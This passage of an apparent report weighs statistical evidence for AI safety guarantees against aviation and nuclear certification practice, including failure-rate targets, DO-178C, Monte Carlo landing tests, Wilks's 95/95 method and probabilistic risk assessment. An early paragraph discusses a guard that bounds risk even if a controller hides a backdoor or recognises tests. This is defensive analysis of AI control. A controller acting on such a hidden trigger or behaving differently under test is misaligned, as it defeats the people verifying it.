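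Sampling strategies can also make a system look safer than it is, because the highest violation probability among the sampled strategies is lower than the true maximum unless the sample includes the worst strategy. D'Argenio and colleagues stress that their confidence level applies only to the strategies they sampled. Their estimates came within 0.01 of the true extremes in the virus model, but missed by more than the stated margin in a model of a self-stabilising algorithm. Sampling strategies is better suited to showing that a system is unsafe, since one strategy with a violation probability above ε is enough.

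A verifier can use the same worst-case reasoning against hidden triggers by treating the controller as the opponent. A simple guard, like the one in Ammann's two-controller design, checks each proposed action against the certificate and replaces any that fails with one that passes. With the original certificate for the toy grid, p is then at most 0.001 even if the controller contains a backdoor or recognises tests, and nobody has to inspect its weights or sample its behaviour.

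The guard needs a world model that correctly predicts the effects of every action, including actions a well-behaved controller would never take. It also needs at least one acceptable action in every state. In the toy grid, suppose the neighbour's cut makes a violation ten times as likely and the controller can do nothing about it. Then no action in the strained state passes the check for 0.001, and the operator has to accept a higher bound or buy another battery.

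## What aviation regulators accept as statistical evidence

Dalrymple and colleagues want makers of dangerous AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft. Aircraft makers have a numerical target for catastrophes, but the evidence they need depends on what might fail. They calculate a probability from measured failure rates for hardware, but for software they follow a prescribed development process and give no probability. For a few tasks, such as automatic landing, they rely on large numbers of simulations.

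### The target of one in a billion

US and European rules for large aeroplanes require every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aeroplane and the people in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that "extremely improbable" means an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same figure. Less serious conditions may be more frequent.

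| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | about 1 in a billion |

British officials worked out the basis of this figure in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and the officials attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aeroplane's systems, so they wanted a new design to have fewer than one such accident in ten million hours. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system together, so the officials divided it equally among a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. EASA concedes in its guidance on *CS 25.1301 Function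 and installation* and the neighbouring rules that the number one hundred was assumed "arbitrarily". An aeroplane with three hundred such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk.

Aviation regulators accept that a safety standard can allow some probability of catastrophe, but they also require more than a low probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also generally considers a calculation alone insufficient, because the data and the method are uncertain. It can still reject a design that meets the probability limit if experience shows that the failure happens.

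### Hardware failure rates

To calculate the probability of a failure condition, engineers usually draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause it. In an example from the FAA, one combination is a hidden failure and an active one. The hidden failure occurs four times in a million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so its probability can reach 4 in 1,000 before a check. The active failure occurs once in ten million hours, so its probability on a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 in ten million. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a billion per flight.

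The tree has seven such combinations. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which meets the target. Even so, the FAA marks the first combination as non-compliant, because a hidden failure that leaves the aeroplane one more failure away from catastrophe may have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Checking for the hidden failure every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would satisfy that limit.

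As with the self-driving car's two sensors, studying each failure separately takes far less data than testing the combination. Engineers need about 30 million hours of operation without the active failure to show with 95% confidence that it occurs no more than once in ten million hours. A common part can accumulate those hours across many aeroplanes. Testing the combination directly would take about 7.5 billion hours. The FAA expects separate studies of shared causes, such as a fire or a leak that damages both parts, to support the assumption that the failures are independent.

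For systems that a fault tree can't easily represent, the FAA recommends Markov analysis, the method used above to find p for the toy grid. In both cases the calculation is exact but its inputs are measured. The FAA acknowledges that failure rates are rarely known precisely and wants applicants to make conservative allowances for the uncertainty. It doesn't ask for a particular confidence level, and it may accept a result up to three times the target as "on the order of" one in a billion.

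This practice fits the third position best, since the regulator is concerned mainly with the data and assumptions behind the model. The FAA's list of standard probabilities shows how far off such inputs can be. One long-used figure gives a 1 in 100 chance per flight of a condition that calls for a stall warning. A later study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre found a chance of 4 in a million, 2,500 times lower. The older figure errs on the safe side, but the arithmetic of a fault tree would not reveal an error in the other direction.

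The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors, so an analysis may assume that pilots respond correctly if the task is reasonable and the warning is clear. The FAA also excludes sabotage from the external events that an analysis covers, so the one-in-a-billion target is not a precedent for a bound that has to hold against an attacker.

### Software and its development process

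Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate the way a pump does. A software fault is present from the start and causes a failure when an input triggers it. Simple systems can be tested exhaustively, but EASA accepts in its guidance that complex ones have too many states for this. For complex systems, regulators rely on development assurance, a set of planned activities to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code.

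The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA, a US standards body, published in 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) describes it as one acceptable way to show compliance. Software that could contribute to a catastrophe must meet Level A, the strictest. Developers must document the requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and measure how thoroughly their tests exercise that code.

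DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". An engineer therefore can't enter a failure probability of one in a billion for Level A software in a fault tree.

It has long been unclear how the levels relate to the target. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* lists the number of objectives at each level of DO-178B, the previous edition, alongside the probability allowed for the corresponding failures.

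| Level | Objectives in DO-178B | Probability allowed for the corresponding failures |
|---|---|---|
| D | 28 | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 57 | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 65 | 1 in 10 million |
| A | 66 | 1 in a billion |

Level A allows a hundredth of the failure probability that Level B allows. It also requires more checks by independent people and adds one objective, a stricter measure of test coverage. For example, if a grid controller discharges a battery only when the frequency is low and the battery is charged, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. Meeting this objective helps find mistakes, but no theorem connects it to a failure probability.

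Airbus objected to a draft of EASA's guidance because it treated the assignment of a development level as a safety objective. EASA replied that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process. This replaces a claim about how often the software fails with a claim about how carefully people developed it. DO-178C doesn't spell out why that care should be enough, so a report published by the FAA had to reconstruct the argument that the standard contains or implies.

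An alternative is the safety case, an explicit argument that a particular system is safe. A guarantee computed against a world model would resemble a safety case more than it would resemble DO-178C. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* says safety cases could provide stronger assurance at lower cost, but it also cites the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found the Nimrod's safety case worthless. One advantage of a shared standard is that many experts have argued over it before any company uses it.

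Developers may also use proof. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out how formal methods can meet some of the objectives, including some that developers would otherwise meet by testing. The developer has to justify that the method is sound, meaning it never declares a property true when it may be false. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012) gives complete examination of models and requirements as one reason to use formal methods. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs on the A380. Tests on the real hardware remain necessary because these proofs cover only the code.

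These rules partly support the second position. Regulators don't accept a sampled failure rate as evidence that critical software meets the target, and they give credit for sound proofs. But they don't require proofs, and they approve most software based on reviews and tests, which don't produce an ε or a δ.

### More than a million years of testing

The reluctance to use software failure rates has a mathematical basis. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

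This target is ten times stricter than a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, but even the easier target is impractical to demonstrate by testing. Demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to accumulate that many.

Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

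Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails on one execution in a million, and the program runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they aren't, it could be as high as about one in 100. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than it predicts.

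For very reliable systems, testing can't establish that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail jointly once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure. Engineers who saw none and took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of three in ten billion per hour, which is more than three hundred times too low.

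The same limit prevents any feasible experiment from showing that formal verification produces more reliable software than voting at this level. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude that the choice between the methods has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Supporters of the second position can't cite a measured advantage for proof here, so their case depends on the logical difference between a proof and a sample.

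Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They examined the evidence a developer might offer, including tests, experience with similar products, fault tolerance and formal proof (which, even when valid, depends on the specification being right). They found that even a combination of these fell far short of justifying a failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

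Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a test of one input takes R seconds, and the system receives K inputs an hour during a mission of t hours, the expected time to the first failure is

R × K × t / P

where P is the failure probability for the mission. With R at a tenth of a second, P at one in a billion and a ten-hour mission, the result depends heavily on how often inputs arrive.

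| Inputs | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't help them. The toy grid controller acts only every five minutes, or 120 times in ten hours. If each test takes a millisecond, a thousand processors would have to run for about 33 hours before a failure would be expected, and for about 100 hours without a failure to establish a bound at 95% confidence. The main difference between this controller and an autopilot is the computing time needed for simulated runs, discussed earlier.

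Butler and Finelli also caution that slow systems tend to do more computing per input, which lengthens each test, and that testers must determine whether each answer was right. Their formula assumes independent inputs, but the grid's state at each step depends on the step before, so a tester would have to simulate whole episodes. Still, their argument against statistical testing is that it takes too long, which is no reason to reject a sampled bound from a simulator that is fast enough and accurate enough.

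### Simulated landings

Regulators do accept simulation as evidence for automatic landing systems. The system must land the aeroplane within a limited area of runway, but a gust at the wrong moment can push it outside. Designers can't control the wind, so the requirement is a probability. Under the European and US criteria, the chance of touching down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway must be at most about one in a million. The same limit applies to landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline.

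Applicants show this with Monte Carlo simulation, randomly varying the wind, the aeroplane's weight, errors in the radio guidance and other variables for each simulated landing. By the failure-free formula, three million landings without a miss support a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence. A thousand processors would need 50 minutes to run them at one second per landing. An applicant who runs only a few thousand landings has to fit a curve to the touchdown points and extrapolate it, and δ doesn't cover the chance that the curve has the wrong shape.

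The European criteria also require more than a good average. Applicants repeat the analysis with one variable fixed at its worst permitted value while the others vary as usual, and the limit is then one in 100,000. A system that always missed in the strongest permitted crosswind would fail this test, even if such winds were too rare to affect the average. Dalrymple's guarantee for every starting condition applies the same idea to far more conditions.

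Flight tests then check whether real touchdown points spread out as the simulator predicts. A hundred real landings without a miss can't directly confirm a miss rate of one in a million. They would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%.

This is the best precedent for the first position, because a regulator accepts a sampled bound on a dangerous event as part of the evidence for approval. It also provides an example for the third position. In the FAA's list of standard probabilities, the older figure for a crosswind above 20 knots is 1 in 100 per flight, while the later Dutch study found 3 in 1,000. If a system missed the runway area on one in 10,000 landings in such winds and never otherwise, the two figures would give overall probabilities of one in a million and 0.3 in a million. Lowering δ would not show which crosswind figure is right.

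### Simulated encounters and the ACAS X tables

Collision avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. When only one of the two aircraft has a system, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires the number of collisions in a standard model of encounters to be at most 18% of what it would be if neither did.

A ratio like this takes few samples to estimate because every simulated run starts with two aircraft already in a dangerous encounter. If 10,000 such encounters would all end in a collision without the system, and 1,700 still do with it, the upper 95% limit on the ratio is about 17.6%, which meets the requirement. The probability of getting into such an encounter has to be estimated separately, in practice from radar records. If that probability is wrong, the estimated collision rate per flight hour will be wrong by the same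 factor.

The FAA sponsored ACAS X, a new family of these systems. Designers wrote the rules for the older systems by hand. For ACAS X, a computer searched for the best advice in each situation and produced a very large table of situations and advice. The search used a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, with penalties for each collision and each unnecessary alert. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated ACAS X on millions of simulated encounters, drawn from separate statistical models fitted to US radar data. In these simulations, a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

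Using separate models for the search and the test guards against a table that performs well only because of quirks in the first model. Both models still describe how aircraft behaved in the past, and new kinds of traffic, such as drones, may meet in ways that the radar records don't contain.

For the same system, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice keeps two aircraft apart, assuming that the pilot follows it within certain limits and that the other aircraft flies straight. They proved this with a theorem prover, then compared the safe regions with the advice table from a version of the system under development. In some situations, the table's advice fell outside the region they had proved safe.

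Such a conflict can arise even when the search works correctly. The computer minimised an average cost, so the result could permit danger in an unlikely situation if that avoided many needless alerts. The simulation results would reflect the same trade-off, because unlikely situations hardly affect the totals. The proof gave every situation equal weight and revealed the conflicts, so engineers could decide which of them to accept. But it assumed that the other aircraft would not manoeuvre, while the simulations included such manoeuvres.

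Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) later applied their verification program, Reluplex, to an experimental version for drones in which 45 small neural networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, replaced the table. Reluplex proved several properties, such as that a network never advises a turn in a certain situation, and found an input that violated another property. These proofs cover what the networks advise but not whether the advice prevents collisions. The designers still had to simulate encounters to assess that, so ACAS X supports using both proof and simulation more than choosing between them.

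### Rules for machine learning

DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. Under the standard, developers trace requirements to code, but no line of code in a trained network corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the runway". Code coverage also means little, since a network has few branches and a handful of images can exercise nearly all of them.

EASA is writing separate rules, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at two levels of automation, in which AI systems either assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to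 apply the general framework to each area of aviation. It expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety.

In a 2026 paper for a meeting of civil aviation authorities, EASA asks applicants for evidence that the system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the set of conditions it is meant for. This includes testing its robustness, monitoring its performance and linking the results to the aircraft's safety assessment. Applicants also have to control how they collect, select and label data, and show that the data are representative. SAE and EUROCAE, which write industry standards, have been working on a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324.

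The proposal builds on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which brings statistics back into software approval. Under this guidance, applicants should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, among other things. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a trained model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it, and it normally holds with probability 1 − δ. EASA therefore accepts a sampled bound as evidence about a machine learning component, which it doesn't do for conventional software. The bound applies only to new data from the same source as the development data, so the requirement that data be representative matters as much as the formula.

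Such a bound is still far from the target for catastrophes. Suppose a runway-detection network makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test images. At 95% confidence, its error rate is then at most about one in a thousand images. At ten images a second, that would allow a mistake every 100 seconds. If any single mistake could be catastrophic, meeting the target of one in a billion per hour would require an error rate below about 3 in 100 trillion images. To show that, testers would need about 100 trillion images with no mistakes.

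An aircraft maker therefore has to design the system so that no single error by the network is catastrophic, for example by comparing the network's output with satellite navigation and handing control to the pilot when the two disagree. The maker then uses the sampled bound as one of several failure rates in the safety assessment, and has to show that whatever causes the network to err doesn't also cause the check to fail.

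## What nuclear regulators accept as statistical evidence

The closest precedent for a sampled bound comes from nuclear power. The owner of a US reactor must show by calculation that the fuel would stay cool enough after a pipe break, and the industry's usual statistical method for this needs as few as 59 random simulation runs.

### The cooling limits and the 95% level

Most power reactors use water to cool the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, but the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. An emergency system then has to pump in more water before the fuel's metal cladding gets too hot.

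eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the online text of the federal rule known as 10 CFR 50.46, sets limits for such an accident. The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the reaction may not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also remain coolable, both at once and in the long term.

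When first issued in 1974, the rule required plant owners to make very pessimistic assumptions. These assumptions restricted how some plants could run, and later experiments showed that real temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore began to allow realistic simulations if owners account for the uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits.

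The rule doesn't say how high the probability must be. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Regulatory Guide 1.157, 1989) accepts 95%, mainly for consistency with engineering practice in similar calculations. The NRC did not derive the figure from the harm an accident would do.

The 95% corresponds to an ε of 5%, but the guide doesn't require any particular δ. If the results follow a bell curve, an owner may add two standard deviations to the average. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, counts the missing confidence level among the gaps in the US rule. Regulators began to ask for a confidence level explicitly after the German company GRS popularised a sampling method that provides one. The usual standard is now "95/95",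 which means at least a 95% probability of staying within the limits, at 95% confidence.

### Wilks's method

GRS took the method from the statistician Samuel Wilks, who published it in 1941 for factory quality control. Engineers give each uncertain input, such as the reactor's initial power, a probability distribution. In each run of the simulation, they draw a random value for every input and record the highest cladding temperature. They report the highest temperature from 59 runs, and the design passes if it is below 2,200°F.

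To see why 59 is enough, let T be the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. Each run has a 0.95 chance of staying below T, so the chance that all 59 do is

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

In the remaining 95.15% of cases, the highest temperature from the runs is at least T, so the engineers can report it as an upper limit on T with 95% confidence. With 58 runs, the chance that they all stay below T would be 5.1%, just over the 5% allowed. The argument works for any number of inputs and any continuous distribution of temperatures.

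This is the failure-free formula with ε and δ both set to 0.05, where a run that reaches 2,200°F counts as a violation. Wilks's version also gives a temperature, so the regulator can see how far it is below the limit.

Engineers can allow for a few bad runs by reporting the second-highest temperature of 93 runs, the third-highest of 124 or the fourth-highest of 153. As with the Clopper–Pearson interval, they have to fix the number of runs in advance.

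Mendizábal Sanz also considers merging the two probabilities into one. The chance that a new run will be hotter than all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1), so 19 runs would be enough for a combined figure of 95%. Mendizábal Sanz recommends keeping the probabilities separate because that is generally stricter.

### Why three limits can need 124 runs

With 59 runs, the highest value of each output is a 95/95 limit for that output alone. But a regulator wants all the outputs to stay within their limits together. If temperature, oxidation and hydrogen varied independently, 59 runs would give only about 58% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs stay below all three reported values. Abraham Wald published an extension of the method in 1943, and under it three outputs need 124 runs for a joint 95/95 limit.

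The outputs tend to rise together, because hotter cladding oxidises faster. The NRC's guide lets an owner consider temperature alone after showing that the other limits would hold with at least the same probability.

Mendizábal Sanz describes another solution, dividing each output by its limit and keeping only the largest ratio. A run that reaches 2,000°F, with 10% oxidation and 0.4% of the possible hydrogen, has ratios of 0.91, 0.59 and 0.40, so its score is 0.91. If all 59 runs score below 1, the design meets the 95/95 standard for the three limits jointly. Engineers need the larger number of runs only if they want a separate upper bound on each output. Similarly, an AI safety specification with a hundred clauses needs no more clean runs than one with a single clause, as long as breaking any clause counts as a violation.

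### Tests of the method

Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks’ Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, tried the method on a simulation program that the NRC uses. They modelled a Swedish experiment in which engineers sprayed water onto an electrically heated replica of a fuel assembly. They ran the model 1,000 times with random values for 31 inputs and treated the 95th percentile of the resulting temperatures as the true value. They then drew 1,000 random sets of 59 runs and counted how many sets contained a temperature above that value. They repeated this for larger sets, and for both uniform and bell-shaped input distributions.

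*Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) measures how far the method overshoots the 95th percentile of a bell curve, which is known exactly. The last column of the table gives the average overshoot as a percentage of the distance from the mean to the true 95th percentile.

| Runs | Value reported | Successes in 1,000 sets, uniform inputs | Successes in 1,000 sets, bell-shaped inputs | Average overshoot |
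|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 949 | 948 | 41% |
| 93 | Second-highest | 955 | 958 | 29% |
| 124 | Third-highest | 956 | 965 | 24% |
| 153 | Fourth-highest | not tested | not tested | 21% |

The theory predicts a count of about 952, and such counts typically vary by about seven by chance, so the two counts just below 950 don't contradict it.

Good designs often fail a test of only 59 runs. A design that exceeds the limit in 1% of possible runs has only a 55% chance of completing 59 without a violation. With 153 runs and up to three violations allowed, its chance of passing is 93%. Hallee and Metzroth recommend 153 runs for safety calculations at their own laboratory.

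These tests check the statistics but not the physics. In Mui and Kozlowski's model, the peak temperature averaged about 960°C, compared with 887°C in the experiment. This error was on the safe side, but more runs of the same model wouldn't have revealed it.

### How the rules deal with errors in the simulation

The NRC requires reactor owners to compare their simulations with experiments. In its guide, it asks for experiments of several sizes, because most test rigs are much smaller than a reactor and a simulation that is accurate for the rig may not be accurate for the reactor.

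Engineers also vary the physics in the model. Seven of Mui and Kozlowski's 31 inputs were coefficients for heat transfer and drag, one of them with an uncertainty of 45%. ε therefore includes some of the possible model error, which changes what it means. A heat-transfer coefficient may have one true value that nobody knows exactly. If the hottest 5% of runs all have a low coefficient, the real plant may exceed the limit in every such accident or in none. The 5% then reflects uncertainty about the coefficient more than how often the plant would exceed the limit.

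The rule requires engineers to analyse the most severe break, so they don't sample its size and position. They typically search for the worst break with the random inputs set to ordinary values, then keep that break fixed while they sample those inputs. They also assume the worst single failure in the safety equipment. The resulting bound applies to a worst case instead of an average over breaks, much like a guarantee against an opponent whose choices aren't assigned probabilities. But the worst break under ordinary conditions may not be the worst under unusual ones, so the NRC asks owners in its guide to justify relying on it.

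Finally, owners have to keep correcting their models after approval. If an owner finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F (28°C), it must report the error to the NRC within 30 days. It must report smaller errors at least once a year.

This supports the third position, that model errors deserve most of the attention. It also supports the first position, because regulators accept a sampled bound with a δ as large as 5% once they are satisfied with the model.

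### Why 95/95 is not the probability of a catastrophe

The 5% applies only if a serious pipe break has already happened. To estimate how often a plant would exceed a cooling limit, we multiply the 5% by the frequency of such breaks.

Suppose that a break happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. This is the lowest frequency at which draft NRC guidance would still require a traditional conservative analysis, according to ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent advisory committee. The frequency of exceeding a limit is then at most

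1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/200,000

per reactor-year. Someone who treats δ as a 5% chance that the bound is false, and assumes that a false bound means certain failure, would replace the 1/20 with 9.75% and get about 1 in 100,000.

For owners who want to change a plant without prior approval, the NRC has proposed capping the total frequency of core damage at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This accident would account for at most about a tenth of that, even if exceeding a cooling limit always damaged the core. Regulators set the limits below the point of damage, so exceeding one often wouldn't damage the core. A containment building also stands between a damaged core and the public. The proposed cap on large early releases of radioactive material is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

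The 59 runs therefore contribute only a factor of 20 to the final figure, while the rarity of pipe breaks contributes a factor of 10,000 and needs its own evidence. Showing from operating records alone, at 95% confidence, that breaks happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would require about 30,000 reactor-years without a break.

An AI developer can't adopt the 95/95 standard without these other protections. In the toy grid, where every run starts in ordinary conditions, the standard would allow one episode in twenty to end in a violation.

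### Testing the software that shuts a reactor down

The cooling simulations assume that the protection system detects the accident and responds. At Sizewell B, a British reactor that started up in 1995, the main protection system depends on software. Its engineers tested the software on many simulated demands and analysed its code. A separate protection system that doesn't use software backs it up.

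To claim with 99% confidence that reactor protection software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, engineers must test it on about 46,000 demands without a failure. If each test takes a minute, one test rig can finish in 32 days. This kind of test can't demonstrate aviation's target of one failure in a billion flight hours, but a reactor's protection system has to act only rarely. If a plant needs it once a year, a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand means one failure in 10,000 years on average, even without the backup system.

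Some nuclear protection systems suit statistical evaluation because their software starts from a fixed state, reacts to a short series of measurements and then resets, so one demand doesn't affect the next (Ladkin 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*).

Ladkin also calculates how much operating history software would need at each safety integrity level (SIL) of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Each level has two targets, one for safety functions that act only on demand and one for those that work continuously. The table gives the failure-free history needed for 99% confidence.

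| Level | Failure probability per demand, below | Demands without a failure | Failure probability per hour, below | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 460 | 1 in a million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 460 million |

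For software that runs continuously at the highest level, a thousand copies running at once would need more than 52 years to accumulate 460 million hours. The standard applies these targets to whole safety functions, including the hardware, and sets no numerical target for software alone. Like aviation regulators, it treats software faults as design mistakes instead of random failures.

The figures are valid only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones and no failure went undetected. Ladkin gives two examples of how easily this can go wrong. In the first, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, acting as a hidden trigger that nobody planted maliciously. If that combination never occurred in the operating history but does occur in the new setting, the software will fail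 there despite its excellent record. In the second, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

Even a very long record may be weak evidence. Suppose a company has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than twice what SIL 3 requires at 99% confidence. An operating system retains information from one moment to the next, so those hours aren't independent trials. Ladkin suggests treating everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial, but then almost every trial has a unique sequence of inputs, and nobody can show that future sequences will have the same distribution. An AI agent that keeps a memory for weeks would have the same problem, whereas a grid controller that resets after every episode would be more like a reactor's protection system.

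Ladkin adds that statistical evidence alone can't satisfy a safety requirement that says a property must hold, because such evidence never provides certainty. This agrees with the second position, but only for requirements worded that way. Testing can meet a requirement for 99% confidence in a stated failure probability.

### Probabilistic risk assessment and the reforms of 2026

Multiplying the frequency of a pipe break by the chance of exceeding a limit is a simple example of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In a full PRA, analysts list the events that could start an accident and draw a tree for each, branching on whether each safety system works. They estimate the branch probabilities from equipment records, fault trees and studies of human error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leak occurs once in 1,000 years, the emergency pumps fail one time in 500, and the operators fail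 to start a backup one time in 20. The whole sequence would then occur once in 10 million years. Adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency.

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is probably the closest thing in nuclear regulation to the world model in guaranteed-safe AI. As with an aircraft's fault tree, many of its inputs are sampled estimates, and its total risk estimate omits any accident sequence that nobody thought of.

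The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a policy on using probabilistic risk assessment since 1995, and in March 2026 it gave the method a larger role in new licensing rules called Part 53. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) describes Part 53 as the first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989. The framework is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

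Part 53 requires a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk or a combination of the two. Under eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, the uses of this analysis include choosing which accidents to analyse and deciding which equipment matters most for safety. The owner must update it at least every five years. But for design-basis accidents, which the plant's safety systems must be able to handle, the rule still requires deterministic methods and a conservative demonstration of safety. For other accidents, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires both defence in depth (several layers of protection) and risk measures that the NRC finds acceptable, so a low calculated risk isn't enough by itself.

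In late October, the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under a 2025 presidential order to speed up licensing. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the change lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes. The NRC (2026) had proposed much broader reforms in July that would also affect existing plants, but these were not yet final when it completed the October change.

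The July proposals would make the required analysis depend on how often the starting event occurs.

| Frequency of the starting event per reactor-year | Analysis required |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Traditional conservative analysis |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Realistic analysis that evaluates the main uncertainties |
| Less than 1 in a million | Generally none |

Engineers would compare the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency with these thresholds, so a poorly known event would get a stricter analysis than a well-studied one with the same best estimate. The advisory committee considers the approach workable but suggests adding criteria for the consequences within each category. Such criteria would matter even more for AI, since an event with a probability of one in a million per year may be tolerable if it affects one region but not if it could affect everyone.

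Owners could also make some changes to their plants without prior approval if a PRA showed that the change would raise the core damage frequency by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. Operating experience couldn't confirm such a small figure directly, because that would take about six million reactor-years without core damage. The committee thinks decades of peer review have made the PRAs of existing plants good enough for this purpose. But owners would also have to show that the change preserves defence in depth and safety margins, and the committee notes that the draft guidance gives few criteria for judging this.

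The NRC now reviews many changes to safety simulations individually. Another proposal in the new rule would let it instead approve an owner's programme for checking its models, and the owner could then make some changes without further review. The checks would be more rigorous where an error would matter more. The committee expects this to appeal to established companies, which have test data and long operating experience, but warns that it may be difficult for developers of advanced reactors, who have much less of either. Developers of a new kind of AI system would face the same problem with their world models.
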